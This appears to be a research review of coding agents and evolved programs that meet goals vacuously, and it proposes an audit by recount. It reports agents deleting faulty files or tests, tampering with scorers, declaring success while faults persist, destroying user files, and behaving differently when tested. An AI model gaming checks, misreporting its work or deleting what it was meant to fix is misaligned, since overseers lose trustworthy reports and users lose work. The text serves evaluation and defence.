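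Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used a repair tool called GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list, discarding the numbers it was meant to sort.

In another experiment, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the stored files when it ran. With the files missing, the scoring routine gave full marks to that program and all its peers. A warden could similarly destroy the records with which the owner compares each bird's health.

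A third project limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. They stayed within the limit because they did no computing.

These cases are clear examples of vacuous satisfaction, since the researchers could inspect the winning programs and see how they got their scores. They don't show how often it happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, which people had sent in because they were surprising. In the repair experiments, the researchers eventually got working programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

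### Coding agents that delete the faulty part

Today's coding agents are language models that read and edit files, run commands and work through many steps without help. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that they remove things to meet a goal. The experiment used pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that each added a small feature. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of them. Most of the defects broke a project rule that isn't apparent from the code itself, such as a ban on printing messages from a certain part of the program. Three Claude models of different sizes worked on each pull request five times, with instructions to fix any problems the pull request introduced and keep the change minimal.

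A separate program then checked whether the defect was gone and whether every non-test file the pull request had added still existed and contained code. The table gives the results for each model's 125 runs.

| Model | Defect gone | Defect gone, files kept | Defect gone, a file removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 48 | 35 | 13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 90 | 59 | 31 |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 100 | 56 | 44 |

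The first column of results corresponds to "no bird is sick" and the second to "the bird is alive and well". The largest model did best on the first measure, with 80 percent against 72 for the medium one, but in almost half of these apparent successes it had removed the bird. It came slightly behind the medium model on the second measure, with 45 percent against 47.

In a further set of runs, a commercial checker gave the agents a list of the defects, with the location of each and the aim of the repair. It also warned an agent when it had removed a file that the pull request added. The small, medium and large models removed files in 7, 2 and 0 of 125 runs. When Wynter switched off only the warning about removed files, removals rose to 19, 29 and 17. Checking that the object still existed therefore greatly reduced removals, even for agents that already had a list of the defects and their locations.

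As far as the experiment shows, the agents working alone had no score to maximize. They were told to fix problems, and deleting a file removes the problems in it. Deletion can also look like a minimal change. A human reviewer might sometimes be right to reject a faulty feature, but these agents were told to repair the change.

Some features of the experiment could have affected the numbers. The agents couldn't compile the code or run tests, which made repairs harder to confirm. The scoring program counted the removal of any newly added file, even one that didn't contain the defect. Wynter's company makes the checker, which is a reason for caution about how much the checker helped, but less so about the deletions by agents working without it.

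### Deleted tests and other forms of cheating

Several larger studies measure how often coding agents cheat, but most of the cheating they report isn't removal. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with tests that the agent could read, change or delete. The researchers hid up to ten more tests per problem, watched for changes to the test files, asked language models to judge the solutions and reviewed suspicious cases by hand. The table shows what three agents did, and how often, on the 145 problems whose tests were fair.

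| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Changed a test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Wrote answers to particular tests into the solution | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Gave a partial solution that suits many of the tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

Only Gemini deleted tests. The percentage amounts to five cases, though the paper mentions six elsewhere. The solution was correct in all of them. Gabor and colleagues think Gemini had learned in training to tidy up its own test files and did the same with these. Gemini gained nothing by deleting them, so these cases aren't vacuous satisfaction.

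The other nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers. The agents wrote the answers the tests expected into their solutions to these problems in 22 to 44 percent of cases, but none deleted a test. Nine problems are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that an agent under pressure to pass unfair tests doesn't necessarily remove them.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) examined logs of one of its own models, Qwen-Turbo, on training tasks that involve repairing real software. The model tampered with tests in 3.69 percent of runs and with the software that runs and scores them in 8.25 percent. These figures include both deletion and editing, so the rate for deletion alone must be lower. The model passed 60 percent of all runs, but only 47 percent of those in which it tampered with tests and 41 percent of those in which it tampered with the scoring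 software. One possible reason is that it tampered mostly when it was already failing.

The Qwen Team also trained the model with a monitor that penalized shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the average share of runs that the monitor flagged fell from 37.8 to 1.3 percent, and the share solved without a flagged shortcut rose from 40 to 61 percent. The monitor mainly targeted agents that looked up existing solutions, so these results don't show whether the model became less likely to delete tests. The same monitor was used for both the penalty and the final measurement, so a shortcut it couldn't detect would be hard to see in the results.

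In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 programs, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests covered one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined features in ways the specification already required. The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent with several other models. All of them scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

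Most of this gap came from features that worked separately but not together, and deliberate cheating was rare. Confirming that every test was still there would not have narrowed the gap. Counting the things a goal is about protects against their removal, but it doesn't show that the work is good.

Evidence from real projects is more reassuring. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 pull requests that showed traces of a coding agent with 95,759 that didn't, across 391 Java projects. Within a project, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request deleted tests were 23% to 49% lower when an agent had taken part. Pull requests made with an agent's help also added tests more often.

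However, the data cover only pull requests that developers accepted, so they probably exclude cases where an agent deleted tests to hide a failure and a reviewer noticed. Deleting a test can also be legitimate. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study of six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the tested code no longer existed.

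### Alerts that stop while the fault remains

Some agents look after running services. Monitoring software raises an alert when a service develops a fault, but the alert can end without the fault being fixed. *SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) reports that a routine that only restarted programs could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in an earlier benchmark, ITBench. Restarting cleared the alert but left the defect in place.

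A restart stops one running copy of a program and starts another. Similarly, the warden might replace a sick bird with a healthy one but leave the source of the infection in the cage, so there would be no sick bird on the day of the inspection.

This finding means that the benchmark's checks would have accepted a useless repair in 44 percent of the problems. It doesn't measure how often agents chose one. Clark and colleagues responded by building 90 problems on live systems and checking whether the fault itself was gone and whether users' requests succeeded. The agents they tested passed these checks in 40 to 79 percent of runs.

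### Why the agent deleted something

A missing object doesn't reveal why the agent removed it. There are at least three possibilities:

- The removal made the goal count as met, as when a program returns an empty list.
- The removal was a step in a repair, as when an agent deletes a damaged database in order to rebuild it.
- The removal was a plain error, as when an agent deletes the wrong folder.

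An investigator can separate these cases by asking whether the goal as written would have been met if the agent had removed the object and then stopped. The answer is no if the agent emptied a database in order to rebuild it, or deleted the wrong folder by mistake. If the answer is yes, the wording rewarded the removal, though the agent may still have had another reason for it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 207 of them, someone had suffered harm or had demonstrated an attack, and 39 percent of those involved deletion. Of all 290 reports, the researchers attributed 76 to the language model pursuing the wrong goal, 50 to it going beyond the scope of its task and 27 to it using a tool incorrectly. A report could have more than one cause.

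Deletions caused by incorrect tool use are simply errors. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which also stands for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory. Most deletions beyond the scope of a task are probably errors too. When a user asked one agent to delete only the files it had created, it deleted all the project's code.

The cases in which the model pursued the wrong goal are more mixed. Some agents deleted files they were supposed to archive or rename, which didn't achieve what the user wanted under any reading. Others changed what a test expected instead of correcting the program, so they altered something rather than removing it. Zhong and colleagues also note that users may overlook deleted code when the errors disappear along with it. This fits vacuous satisfaction well, because deleted code contains no errors, but the study doesn't count such cases separately.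 It also can't show how common any of this is, since people report disasters but not the many times an agent deletes nothing it shouldn't.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports that agents sometimes destroy things while trying to recover from a failure. It covers cases where an agent's code fails partway, after some of its commands have already taken effect. For example, the agent might have put an item in a shopping cart and saved an address before the order failed. Trofimov and Novikov replayed 200 recorded runs in simulated apps and could judge the outcome of 143 confirmed cases. In 30 of these, the agent did harm while trying to recover. It repeated something it had already done in 20 cases, destroyed something unrelated to the task in 4 and made some other wrong change in 6.

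In three of the four destructive cases, the model gpt-oss-20b emptied a cart that had items in it before the run. It did this while retrying its task, and an empty cart wouldn't have counted as success. These are serious mistakes, but they aren't evidence that agents remove things to satisfy a goal.

The most widely reported case is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that one of Amazon's cloud services had failed for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The four people said the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report.

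Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only a tool that customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage in its cloud business "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

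The two accounts of the December failure are compatible, because Amazon explained why someone or something had permission to do the damage, while the newspaper's sources described what the agent did with it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Even if Kiro did delete it, the reported plan was to recreate it afterwards, which makes the deletion a step in a repair. The published accounts don't include the engineers' instruction, so outsiders can't tell whether deletion alone would have counted as success.

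The clearest evidence that systems remove an object to satisfy a goal about it therefore comes from the evolved programs and the files deleted in Wynter's experiment. The agents that learned to end their own episodes to escape penalties are a related case.

### An audit by recount

An owner can test an agent for removal in five steps:

1. Before the agent starts, list by name every object that the goal is about. Keep the list where the agent can't change it.
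2. Fix the denominator, so that every later score is a share of the objects on that list.
3. When the agent reports that it has finished, inspect the objects themselves or the running system, and not the alert or the agent's report.
4. In a trial, make removal an easy option and record whether the agent takes it.
5. Recount the objects against the list, both at the end and some time later.

Suppose a project has 100 tests, of which 92 pass and eight fail, and the owner tells an agent to make sure that every test passes. The agent deletes the eight failing tests. The testing software now reports that 92 of 92 tests pass, or 100%. The owner's list still has 100 tests, so the pass rate against that list is 92%, the same as before.

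The table compares this with other things the agent might do about the eight failing tests.

| What the agent does | Reported score | Score on the fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92/100 = 92% | 92% |
| Corrects the program so that all eight pass | 100/100 = 100% | 100% |
| Deletes or skips all eight | 92/92 = 100% | 92% |
| Corrects the program for five and deletes three | 97/97 = 100% | 97% |
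| Deletes all eight and writes eight easy ones | 100/100 = 100% | 92% |
| Weakens all eight until they pass | 100/100 = 100% | 92%, using saved copies |

Counting the tests would expose the deletions but not the eight substitutes, for the same reason that requiring a minimum number of birds doesn't protect any particular bird. To expose weakened tests, the owner has to save a copy of the originals and run those. Birds can't be copied, so the owner has to decide in advance how to score a missing one. If the warden kills the one sick bird out of five, the warden's score is 4/5 = 80% if the owner counts the dead bird as not well, but 4/4 = 100% if the owner leaves it out.

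Some removals are legitimate, such as deleting the tests for a feature the owner has decided to drop. If three of the eight failing tests belong to that feature, the owner takes them off the list before the agent starts, and the initial score becomes 92/97, or about 95 percent.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model for inspecting a live system. In each of its 20 tasks, an agent must repair a faulty service. After the agent finishes, the system keeps receiving traffic for three minutes. The software then restarts the repaired part or sets off the fault's trigger again, and checks that protected data still exist. This prevents an agent from passing by deleting queued work to clear a backlog.

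The later checks matter because a change can be in place when the agent declares the job finished and then not last, as happened in 782 of the 1,948 failures. In 756 failures, some of them among those 782, the agent declared success while the service was still performing badly. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents tend to stop once the alarm is quiet. Similarly, an owner who counted the birds only on the evening of the warden's report could miss a death the next morning.

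They also test the checks by confirming that a known good repair passes and that doing nothing fails. The owner of an audit for removal should add a simple script that deletes the object and does nothing else. If the script passes, the audit has the same weakness that vacuity detection is meant to find in a formula, and the owner should correct it before using it on an agent.

The trial in the fourth step can follow *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), which planted shortcuts in text-based games, such as a hidden file containing the answer. Software recorded whenever a model used one, so no human or language model had to judge what the player was trying to do. Averaged over four kinds of shortcut, the rates ranged from 8.5 percent of trials for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. The same method would work for the warden, but these rates don't carry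 over, because none of the shortcuts involved removing what the goal was about. An owner could leave the aviary door unlocked while a sick bird needs five days of medicine, and record whether the warden lets the bird out.

Their results also suggest how to set up the trial. Models generally took shortcuts more often as the games became harder, so a trial with only mild illnesses would probably make the warden look safer than it is. Some models found a shortcut only after several games, then nearly always used it again, so the trial should run for several rounds, with the agent keeping its memory between them. Forbidding shortcuts in the instructions reduced them but didn't stop them, so a warning can't replace the trial. An aviary in which every bird is well is also worth including, because when Wynter gave agents working alone five pull requests without defects, they usually edited the code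 anyway.

A small trial can easily miss a rare behaviour. If the warden removes one sick bird in a hundred, the chance of seeing no removals in 100 independent trials is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. When n independent trials show no removals, the upper limit on the true rate, with 95 percent confidence, is about 3/n. In Wynter's experiment, the largest model with the full checker removed nothing in 125 runs, so the limit would be 2.4 percent if the runs were independent. The real uncertainty is greater, because those runs repeated the same 25 pull requests.

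An agent may also behave differently in a trial than it does at work. Lehman and colleagues describe a case involving digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Charles Ofria wanted to eliminate any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, so he measured each one in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to respond to the test's unchanging inputs by not copying themselves, and outside the test they kept evolving to copy themselves faster. Making the inputs resemble normal conditions helped only partly. Ofria solved the problem by measuring the organisms in their normal environment. For the same reason, the owner should keep recounting after the warden has passed its trial and started work.

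Counting the items again reveals a removal only after it has happened, when it may be too late to undo. In 40 percent of the file reports with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover what was lost. The agent's own account is also a poor warning, because the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent of the cases where its reaction was known.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows an agent the effects of its commands and holds all its changes until the user approves them. They tried it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, so it left them for the user to reject. An agent is likely to do the same with a removal that satisfies the goal as written, so the owner should check the list of objects before approving the changes.
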